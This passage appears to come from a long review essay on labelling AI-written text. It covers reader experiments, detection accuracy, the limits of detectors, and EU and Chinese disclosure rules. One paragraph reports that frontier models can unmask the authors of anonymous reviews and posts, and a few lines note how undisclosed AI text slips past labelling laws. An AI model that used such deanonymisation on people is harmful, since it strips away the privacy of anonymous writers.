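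Older participants were an exception, moving about three points less with the AI label than with the human one. Gallegos and colleagues also repeated the analysis without people who disbelieved their label, which removed 74 from the human-label group and 29 from the AI-label group. The gap between the two labels grew to 1.82 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the 74 doubted the label because the message sounded like a chatbot, they may also have found the message less convincing, and removing them would exaggerate the gap.

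The messages relied on evidence and expert endorsement, which may persuade readers no matter who supplies them. Gallegos and colleagues suspect that an AI label would do more to weaken an appeal based on personal experience. Earlier studies described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) seem to conflict with theirs. In one, readers judged arguments with an AI label less persuasive than the same arguments with a human label. But an argument can still change readers' minds even when they judge it less persuasive.

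A larger study in Britain did find an effect on perceived accuracy. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 adults a news article about universal basic income. Half of them saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated the article. The researchers drew participants at random from postal addresses, so they represent the public better than the paid online volunteers in most of these experiments.

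The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy, but did not affect support for the policy or general concern about misinformation. It lowered perceived accuracy less among participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. The reported figures imply a drop of roughly 0.08 points for this group and 0.24 for the others. Wang and colleagues had expected the explanation to make the drop larger, and suggest that it may instead have made AI seem normal.

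The systematic review *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* mostly found either no effect on the credibility of the message or an effect that depended on conditions. Trust in the outlet or the production process was less secure.

In the research-blog experiment, disclosure may even have helped. Keenan and colleagues found that their 366 readers rated ChatGPT's blogs slightly lower than researchers' blogs, but that the difference almost vanished when ChatGPT's blogs carried an AI disclosure. Keenan and colleagues think disclosure removed an unpleasant uncertainty about the author. That could be true only if readers doubted the label, because everyone who did not see an AI disclosure read that a team of researchers had written the blog. The AI disclosure also said that the researchers had reviewed the text and took full responsibility for it, which alone could have reassured readers.

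Both results are weak, since they pass only a loose threshold (p < 0.1) and each of the four groups had only about 90 people. They are still relevant to difficulty. ChatGPT's blogs were easier to read, but the readers, more than 80% of whom had at least a master's degree, seem to have preferred something more technical.

Festor and colleagues found a clearer label effect when they repeated their experiment with 500 new participants and showed the label on every page with a small icon. Advice labelled human averaged 3.91 for quality, compared with 3.60 for advice labelled AI. Ratings of emotional empathy, the sense that the author shares the reader's feelings, were 3.41 with the human label and 3.08 with the AI label. Advice written by GPT-4 still scored 0.59 points higher for quality than advice written by humans, a difference almost twice as large as the label's effect.

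Festor and colleagues call the evidence for a bias against AI limited, while Raj and colleagues call the penalty persistent. Yet the effects on quality were almost the same, at 0.26 standard deviations in the second advice experiment and 0.24 for creative writing. The teams differ mostly in what they compare the penalty with.

In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found no reliable penalty for an AI label on short fiction. Their 254 readers each saw one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a seven-point index of creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, the stories averaged 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label.

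The gap between the two labels is about 0.14 standard deviations, with a margin of error from roughly −0.17 to 0.45. The penalty Raj and colleagues found is well within that range. With about 80 readers per label, the study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a penalty that large, so its result does not contradict theirs.

Readers typically estimated that the story had taken 148 minutes to write when it was labeled human, 75 when it had no label and 6 when it was labeled AI. People who guessed a longer time also enjoyed the story more. If thinking the story took longer had made people enjoy it more, the AI label should have greatly reduced their enjoyment, but it hardly did. More likely, the link exists partly because people who enjoy a story assume that someone worked hard on it.

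### Which opinions change

The experiments' results are more consistent when grouped by what readers were judging. The table compares an AI label with a human label, except in the studies by Schilke and Reimann and by Wang and colleagues, which compare it with no mention of AI.

| Readers' judgement | Study | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Time the author spent | Todasco and Cesare | From 148 minutes to 6 |
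| Trust in the person or firm | Schilke and Reimann | Down 16 to 20% in three examples |
| Appeal of creative writing | Raj and colleagues | Down 6.2%, or 0.24 standard deviations |
| Quality of relationship advice | Festor and colleagues | Not reliable at first; down 0.26 standard deviations with a more visible label |
| Accuracy of a news article | Wang and colleagues | Down 0.163 on a five-point scale |
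| Support for a policy | Gallegos and colleagues | No reliable change |

An AI label changes readers' ideas about the author most, their opinions of the text a little, and their views on its subject hardly at all. This makes sense because the label is direct evidence about the author but gives no reason to support or oppose, say, a basic income. Readers rate the labelled text lower in some experiments and about the same in others, and the drops are small enough that a study of a few hundred people may not detect them.

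### What happens to text without a label

Readers who see labels on some texts may also read the unlabelled ones differently. None of the label experiments described above measured this, because each participant read either one text or several with the same label. Two older ideas suggest what might happen.

Maurice Jakesch and four colleagues described the *Replicant Effect* in 2019. They showed people profiles of Airbnb hosts and varied what they said about who had written them. Participants distrusted the hosts behind supposedly AI-written profiles only when they thought they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles. The study predates the era of chatbots, and a mixture no longer seems necessary, since Raj and colleagues found a penalty for AI labels among people who read only one piece. A mixture might still enlarge the penalty by inviting comparison.

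Gordon Pennycook and three colleagues reported in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made people believe false headlines without warnings more. This is called the *implied truth effect*. Readers seemed to take the missing warning as a sign that the headline had passed a check. Similarly, once readers know that AI text is supposed to carry a label, unlabelled text might seem more human, and perhaps more accurate. Wang and colleagues mention this risk, but their design could not test it.

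A little arithmetic shows how the mistake could arise. Let *b* be the share of all texts that AI wrote and *s* the share of those that carry a label, and suppose that no human text does. Then

share of unlabelled texts that AI wrote = *b*(1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *bs*)

Suppose AI wrote 40% of a set of texts. Readers who believe that 90% of AI texts are labelled should expect AI to have written about 6% of the unlabelled ones. If only 20% of AI texts are labelled, the true figure is about 35%. Readers can reason correctly and still be far off because they overestimate how many people follow the labelling rule.

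Labelling some AI texts would probably have only a small effect on how much readers enjoy unlabelled ones. Lowering a reader's estimate that AI wrote a story from 40% to 6% removes about a third of the creative-writing penalty, or roughly 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. The effect on trust in the author could be larger. Researchers could test for it by showing readers two identical sets of texts, with labels on some of the AI texts in only one set, and comparing readers' opinions of the texts that are unlabelled in both.

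### Labels that say how much AI did

Most labels indicate only whether AI was used, though much writing is part human and part AI. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, tested labels that state a percentage. They used 18 Japanese texts, including an apology letter, a diary entry, an encyclopedia entry and a passage from a novel. GPT-4o wrote all of them, and a human made light corrections.

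Each of 261 participants read four of the texts and rated the supposed author of each on trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability, and on whether they would want further contact. They then learned that AI had generated or edited from 0% to 100% of the text, in steps of ten. The software highlighted that share of the sentences, chosen at random, and participants rated the author again.

All five ratings fell further as the stated share rose. Overall, disclosure lowered ratings most for letters and emails to friends. The author's ratings for trustworthiness fell about a third of a point more for these than for descriptive texts such as the encyclopedia entry, and ratings for caring and likability fell about half a point more, on scales from −3 to 3. Competence ratings fell less for letters than for descriptive texts, perhaps because few people judge a friend's letter on expertise.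 Participants who knew more about AI were more tolerant of it.

Their comments suggest that people distinguish between AI helping a writer and AI replacing one. Of 183 comments that described the AI use as appropriate or merely supportive, 68% concerned texts with a stated share below 50%. Of 103 that complained about a lack of human effort, three quarters concerned texts with a share of 50% or more. But one participant objected to a share of only 10% in an apology. The statistical model assumes that each extra ten percentage points has the same negative effect, so it cannot show whether help becomes too much at a particular point.

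The graded response seems to conflict with the creative-writing experiments, in which "a person using AI" did as badly as "AI". Readers may assume full automation when a label is vague. Altay and Gilardi, whom Wang and colleagues cite, concluded that this assumption is why people distrust headlines labelled AI-generated. A percentage leaves less room for it. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) also found that the type of help mattered, with quality ratings falling most when AI had generated content.

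A detailed disclosure of AI use can lower readers' trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, 40 people read news stories with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed one lowered their trust, but both disclosures made them check sources more often. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small effect of the one-line disclosure on trust.

The procedure used by Nakano and colleagues probably exaggerates the drops in ratings. Participants rated an author, received one new piece of information and then answered the same questions again, which hints that their answers should change. The information could also work in the author's favour. Some participants raised their ratings when told that the AI share was 0%, and one praised the author as intelligent, capable and sincere, although GPT-4o had written that text too.

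## The case for telling the public, premise by premise

Experiments can show how an AI label changes readers' opinions, but not whether writers and publishers owe readers that information. The argument that they do can be set out like this:

1. Readers cannot reliably tell whether a human or an AI wrote a text.
2. Their mistakes follow a pattern, and they tend to credit clear AI prose to people.
3. Readers have an interest in knowing who or what wrote the text.
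4. A label corrects the mistake at an acceptable cost.
5. Writers and publishers can state AI use simply.
6. Therefore, writers and publishers should tell the public when AI wrote a text.

The conclusion could hold without the premise about clear prose, because random mistakes also leave readers misinformed. Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse, because anyone who knows the pattern can exploit it.

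### Readers cannot tell, but software can

Most readers in earlier experiments could not reliably tell AI text from human text, but they may no longer need to. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave language models a single text, without web access or samples of anyone's writing, and asked who had written its prose and who had supplied its ideas. Ten models judged 36,427 documents averaging about 750 words. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by humans. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector whose maker employs one of the researchers, also recognised 97% and flagged no human text.

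Models have improved quickly. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, released in 2024, was right about both prose and ideas 27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four combinations. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, was right 91% of the time.

This accuracy makes accusations far more trustworthy. Suppose AI wrote one text in 50. Out of 10,000 texts, Gemini would flag 194 of the 200 AI texts and about one of the 9,800 human ones, so more than 99% of its accusations would be right. For the five skilled human readers, the figure was 35%. Gemini did worse on recent news, flagging 0.5% of 812 new articles that Pangram had judged human. If all those flags were mistakes and the rate held generally, about 80% of Gemini's accusations in the example above would be right.

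Better software cannot remove every error, however. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains why by imagining two lotteries that produce texts, one for humans and one for AI. Each possible text *x* has a probability P_H(*x*) of coming out of the human lottery and P_A(*x*) of coming out of the AI one. If the two sources are equally common, the best possible detector chooses whichever gives the text a higher probability, and its error rate is

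½ × the sum over all texts of the smaller of P_H(*x*) and P_A(*x*).

Suppose there were only three possible essays, which humans write with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and AI with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If half the essays came from each source, even the best possible detector would be wrong 30% of the time, which is half the sum of the smaller probabilities (0.1, 0.3 and 0.2). It could be certain about an essay only if one of the sources never produced it.

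Gemini's results are compatible with this limit. Since it missed 3% of AI texts and flagged almost no human ones, the two sources can overlap by at most about 3% in those collections. But Schnell points out that neither human nor AI writing has a single distribution. Schoolchildren, novelists and scientists writing in a second language all write differently, so a detector that separates one pair of sources well may fail on another.

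His main example is a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which found that AI detectors were biased against non-native English writers. Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the figure fell to 11.6%. Fancier words made those detectors less likely to flag the essays, while inexperienced readers took fancy words as a sign of AI.

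Readers also cannot learn a text's full history from the finished text alone. Schnell imagines an instructor whose software labels an essay "98% AI-generated". To accuse the student, the instructor must infer from the essay's resemblance to AI text that it came from AI, then that this student used AI, and then that doing so broke the rules. Each inference needs evidence from outside the essay, such as drafts or a conversation in which the student explains the argument.

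Even a perfect detector would help only the readers who used it. Zhu and Molnar found that people who receive an ordinary message assume a human wrote it, and people rarely check a text they have no doubts about. A browser or social media platform could check every text automatically and show the verdict, but that would amount to a label applied by someone other than the writer. The existence of detectors therefore does little to show that the public need not be told, since automatic detection is itself a way of telling them.

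Frontier models can also identify some anonymous authors, a risk that trained detectors do not bring. With a slightly different prompt, Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 unpublished anonymous reviews from a machine-learning conference, and the user behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. So a reader who suspects that an anonymous post is AI-written could learn who wrote it by asking almost the same question.

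### A pattern that depends on the text

Readers take clear prose for human work in some settings, but this habit misleads them only where AI writes the easier text, as GPT-4 did with scientific summaries but not with exam essays. The habit may be becoming more useful. Desai and colleagues cite a finding by Clark and colleagues that leading models from different companies share a dense style that people find harder to read. Readers who take dense prose for AI work might therefore often be right about text that these models write without special instructions.

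This objection shows that the premise is too general, but a narrower version still holds. Anyone who publishes AI text can ask for plain prose, which ordinary readers will tend to attribute to a person. Someone who wants to mislead readers does not need this pattern to hold in every genre, because they can generate several versions and choose the one that sounds most human, as Jakesch and colleagues did with online profiles.

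Labels on AI text would help readers who mistake clear AI prose for human writing, but they would do little for a scientist wrongly accused of using AI because their summary is dense. The lack of a label on that summary would be evidence in the scientist's favour only if readers trusted other people to label their AI text.

### Does the author matter if the text is true?

Perhaps readers only need a text to be true and clear, and it doesn't matter who wrote it. Summaries of scientific papers best support this view, because readers understood GPT-4's versions better than the scientists' own. Labelling a summary as AI-written would teach readers nothing more about the research, and it could make the summary seem less accurate, as a note crediting ChatGPT did with a British news article. A journal that used such labels might therefore put readers off the version they understood best.

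Readers can tell whether a summary is clear, but usually not whether it is true. Someone who cannot follow the original paper has to rely on what they know about how the summary was written. AI authorship is useful evidence if models make different mistakes from scientists, or if AI text is less likely to have been checked.

Desai and colleagues provide an example of such mistakes. They gave 34 models only the topic and length of news articles and asked them to write their own. Other models then tried to identify which company's model had written each article. Their explanations described Google's models as inventing named sources and quotations, and OpenAI's as pointing out gaps in the evidence. An invented quotation is as easy to read as a real one, so readers can't detect it by how clear the text is. The difference between companies also suggests that a label saying only "AI" is crude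 evidence of accuracy.

If the risk is that nobody checked the text, readers would learn more from being told whether someone checked it than from being told who wrote it. A summary that GPT-4 wrote and the study's lead scientist corrected may be safer than one that a tired scientist wrote alone. In factual writing, then, knowing the author matters to readers mostly as a way of knowing who verified the text and who will answer for its errors.

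Other interests do depend on who wrote the text, even when it is true and clear. The recipient of an apology wants to know whether the sender meant it, and a fluent apology written by a model is poor evidence of that. Readers also use the number of people who say something as evidence. Fifty reviews by fifty customers are better evidence about a hotel than fifty reviews that one person generated in a minute, even if every sentence in them is plausible.

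### Who pays for a label

Writers who disclose AI use face the disclosure penalty, even where disclosure is compulsory, while those who don't disclose it avoid the penalty. Undisclosed users may also benefit from other people's honesty if readers assume that unlabelled text is human work.

There is some evidence of such a side effect for pictures. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026), a paper on crediting AI use in social media posts, describes an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues. Labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the false claims that accompanied them, but participants also became more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled ones. They seem to have used the labels, which only showed how a picture was made, to judge whether the claim was true.

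Incomplete labelling makes that mistake more harmful. LeeYouk also cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues, in which only 61% of the test posts that carried standard hidden signals of AI origin received a label. At that rate, if AI made 40% of the pictures in a feed and all the AI pictures carried such signals, about one in five of the unlabelled pictures would still be AI-made.

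Better detection could make silence less attractive. In the earlier example, a writer who is exposed loses twice as much trust as one who admits using AI, so silence is the better choice as long as the chance of exposure is below one half. Leading models recognise AI prose in about 80% of documents in which a person supplied the ideas, so a writer who had AI polish a draft would do better to admit it only if the chance of someone checking was above about 62%. The chance is higher than that with an editor who checks every submission, but almost never with the recipient of a friendly email.

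Some loss of trust is justified. If a reader thinks less of a condolence letter after learning that a chatbot wrote it, the label has corrected a false impression of the sender, which is its purpose. The loss is harder to defend when someone develops an argument alone, uses AI to correct the English and is then treated like someone who pasted in a chatbot's reply. Whether the loss is acceptable therefore depends on whether a label can distinguish between these writers.

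### One label for many kinds of use

Schnell lists several writers who are hard to classify. One drafts an essay and asks AI to correct the grammar. Another accepts an outline from AI but writes every sentence. A third gives AI the argument, gets back a draft and rebuilds every paragraph. "AI-generated" could mean that some of the final words came from a machine, that most of them did, or that the main idea did, and which of the three essays count depends on the definition. His own paper is also hard to classify, because GPT-5.6 Pro suggested structures and titles and wrote portions of early drafts, but he then rewrote most sections, corrected errors and took responsibility for the result.

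Desai and colleagues simplify the problem by separating a document's ideas (what its author decided to say) from its prose. The table shows how often Fable 5.2 identified the source of the ideas and the source of the prose in a sample of 860 documents.

| Source of ideas | Source of prose | Right about the ideas | Right about the prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 100% | 100% |
| AI | Human | 98% | 100% |
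| AI | AI | 89% | 97% |
| Human | AI | 99% | 81% |

A labelling rule based on who wrote the words would require a label when AI wrote up a person's ideas, but not when a person put AI's ideas into their own words. Readers who care about style might accept that, but readers who want to know whose judgement they are relying on would prefer the opposite.

The 81% also reflects a disagreement about definitions. Desai and colleagues counted every document that a model had edited as AI prose, however light the edit. In the most lightly edited version of one collection, the model had changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold, so the researchers did not score Pangram on these documents. If specialists draw the line in different places, an ordinary publisher can't be expected to know where to draw it without help.

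LeeYouk proposes replacing the yes-or-no label with a record of how a work was made. In the system, which handles pictures rather than text, creators state which tool they used and why, mark the parts that AI changed and can attach source images and prompts. In a trial with 15 creators and 15 viewers, creators said that it helped them explain their decisions precisely, and viewers became more aware of partial editing. However, viewers who thought well of a disclosure did not always trust the picture. People interviewed during the system's design also disagreed about how much to reveal. One creator regarded prompts as private creative work. Another had used AI to extend pictures without saying so, for fear that viewers would assume AI had made the whole post.

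Detailed records have drawbacks for readers too. Detailed disclosures of AI use lowered trust in news stories, as described earlier. Jakesch and colleagues note that people largely ignore routine notices, and they see little need for one on every message written with autocorrect or a suggested reply.

The premise is easiest to defend if the label tries to do only a little. "AI drafted this summary, and the scientists who ran the study checked it" fits on one line and answers the questions that matter most for factual writing. The label can link to the full record. No short label could tell someone exactly how much of a love letter was the sender's own.

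### The European rule

The European Union has adopted part of the argument. Its AI Act requires organisations and professionals to disclose when they use AI to generate or alter text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The official wording, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, exempts text that has undergone human review or editorial control and for which a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility. It also exempts some uses in law enforcement.

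The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force days earlier postponed many of the Act's other rules but not this one. The only paragraph of Article 50 that it replaced deals with codes of practice, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A separate duty requires AI companies to add machine-readable marks to generated content. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply with that duty if their systems were already on the market. Publishers cannot use these marks as their disclosure, because readers cannot see them.

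In guidelines issued in July, the European Commission (2026) explains what counts as publication, public interest and human review. Text is published if a fairly large and open-ended number of unrelated people could read it, whether or not they pay. Public interest covers politics, health, the environment, consumer safety and any scientific or cultural development that may be a subject of public debate. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, which includes at least checking the facts. Correcting the grammar or having another AI system review the text is not enough. The exemption also lapses if someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has approved the text.

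The table applies these guidelines to kinds of text from the earlier experiments and shows what happened there when readers were told that AI had written the text.

| Text | European duty to label | What readers thought after learning of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Message to a friend or an employer | None, because private correspondence is not published | Much worse of the sender |
| Short story or poem | None, if it is fiction or art that does not aim to inform | Slightly less appealing |
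| News article | Yes, unless someone reviews it and takes responsibility | Slightly less accurate |
| Argument about public policy | Yes, with the same exception | No reliable change in support |

The European duty therefore doesn't apply where AI authorship matters most to readers, but does apply where it changes their opinions least. The rule's aim, which concerns information more than sincerity or art, helps explain this. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* cites the risks of misinformation, manipulation and fraud, and says that people should be able to adjust how much they trust and rely on AI.

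Many readers learn nothing from this rule. Someone who buys an AI-written fantasy novel has no right to be told, and neither does an employer who receives an AI-written cover letter. A newspaper can publish an AI-written article without a label if an editor has checked it. The guidelines say that the responsible party's details should be easy to find, but a website may put them in its terms and conditions. When European readers see no label on an article, they can't tell whether a person wrote it, an editor approved an AI draft or the publisher ignored the law.

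The exemption works well for the scientific summaries. A university that posts GPT-4's summary of a study on a matter of public debate must label it if nobody has checked it. If a researcher verifies the content and the university takes responsibility for it, the label is optional, and readers can get the clearer version without a warning that might put them off. In the guidelines' examples, an academic blog altered with AI is similarly exempt after internal peer review, but an AI-generated book on climate change that its author sells online without any competent review needs a label.

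*AI-generated journalism* (2024), a critique written before the rule applied, argued that Article 50 left many uncertainties and risked doing too little to protect people from manipulation. The guidelines have since settled some of the definitions. Publishers can also sign a voluntary code, which offers a public EU icon for labels, according to the law firm Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling AI-Generated Content* (2026). The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI transparency in European news media* (2026) set out to study newsroom practice by comparing what news organisations tell their audiences with the safeguards they describe.

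### The Chinese rule

China's labelling rules depend on the technology used to produce a text, not on its subject. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. Services that generate text must add a visible notice at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between, and put a hidden mark in the file's metadata. Users who post AI-generated material must declare it. Platforms must look for the hidden mark and, depending on the evidence, tell viewers that a post is, may be or is suspected of being AI-generated.

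This rule covers much that the European rule leaves out, including fiction, and the duty to label remains even after careful human review. Its three grades of certainty are also more honest than a simple yes or no. But text is the easiest kind of content to separate from its mark, because a paragraph copied from a chatbot and pasted into a post carries no metadata. A service may also supply text without the visible notice at a user's request, provided it explains the user's duty to label and keeps a record for at least six months. Readers then depend on the user to disclose that the text is AI-generated or on the platform to suspect it.

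Someone who wants to deceive readers can evade both laws by pasting the text without saying that AI wrote it. Under the European rule, readers of even the most honest publishers also go uninformed if the publisher relies on the exemption. The Chinese rule informs more of these readers, but it puts the same notice on checked and unchecked summaries.

### Labels for human work

If dishonest users will not label AI text, human writers could label their own. The people doing the labeling would then be the ones who gain from it, and writers of dense prose could respond when readers wrongly suspect them of using AI. But people can also gain by falsely claiming human authorship. LeeYouk distinguishes signals that stay honest only through social enforcement from signals that are hard to fake. A "written by a human" label is the first kind, while drawing live in front of an audience is much closer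 to the second.

Schnell suggests that writers make the claim harder to fake by keeping draft histories and notes, writing in authenticated or supervised workspaces, and explaining the work aloud. He adds that none of these is foolproof. A cryptographic signature, for example, can show that a record has not been altered, but not that it was true or complete.

Detectors are better suited to checking such claims than to policing everything people write. Suppose authors submit 10,000 texts for a human-made label and AI secretly wrote 500 of them. With Gemini's rates on the benchmark texts, a publisher would catch 485 of these and wrongly reject about one human author. With the higher false-alarm rate from the recent news articles, it would wrongly reject about 48, who would need a way to appeal. The check would also miss many texts that AI had only polished.

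The label would still need a definition of human work. In LeeYouk's design study, which interviewed only six people, participants worried about ambiguous categories and people using the credit strategically. Someone would have to decide whether a writer who used a grammar checker qualifies, and a strict rule would exclude people who need help with the language. The label could also harm those who do not apply for it. If most professional authors had one, readers might assume that AI wrote the work of a student or blogger who had no saved draft history.

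### A recognisable way of writing for AI

Jakesch and colleagues suggest that AI systems could be "self-disclosing by design" and write in a recognisable "AI accent", so readers would not need to look for a label or run any software. Developers would avoid features that people wrongly take as signs of human writing, such as informal speech, and use ones that people already associate with machines.

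Readers tend to suspect that difficult text was written by AI, so an accent based on their existing beliefs would make AI text harder to read. The scientific summaries would lose the clarity that made them useful. A better accent would use something unrelated to difficulty, such as an unusual punctuation mark or a fixed way of opening a paragraph, which readers could learn to recognise.

AI companies' models already have accents of a kind, though the companies did not design them as disclosures. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to the explanations Desai and colleagues collected, OpenAI's models tend to omit the comma before "and" in a list, while Anthropic's put spaces around dashes. Some open models wrote so much like another company's that the detectors usually misidentified them. Most people would miss such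 habits, although the readers who often worked with chatbots had learned to notice others.

A deliberate accent could be obvious to everyone, but it would be easy to remove. A user could ask a different model to rewrite the text in ordinary English, or run an open model that had never learned the accent. People might also pick it up, as scholars did with some of the words ChatGPT overuses. Anyone whose natural style resembled the accent would face more suspicion.

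The accent would treat partial use of AI more harshly than a label does, because it leaves no room for explanation. A person who thought through an argument and asked AI only to improve the English would get back a text that sounded machine-written throughout. The proposal suits text that AI writes on its own, such as customer-service chatbot replies or automated weather reports, because there is no human author to misrepresent and a reader who recognises the accent learns as much as they would from a short label.
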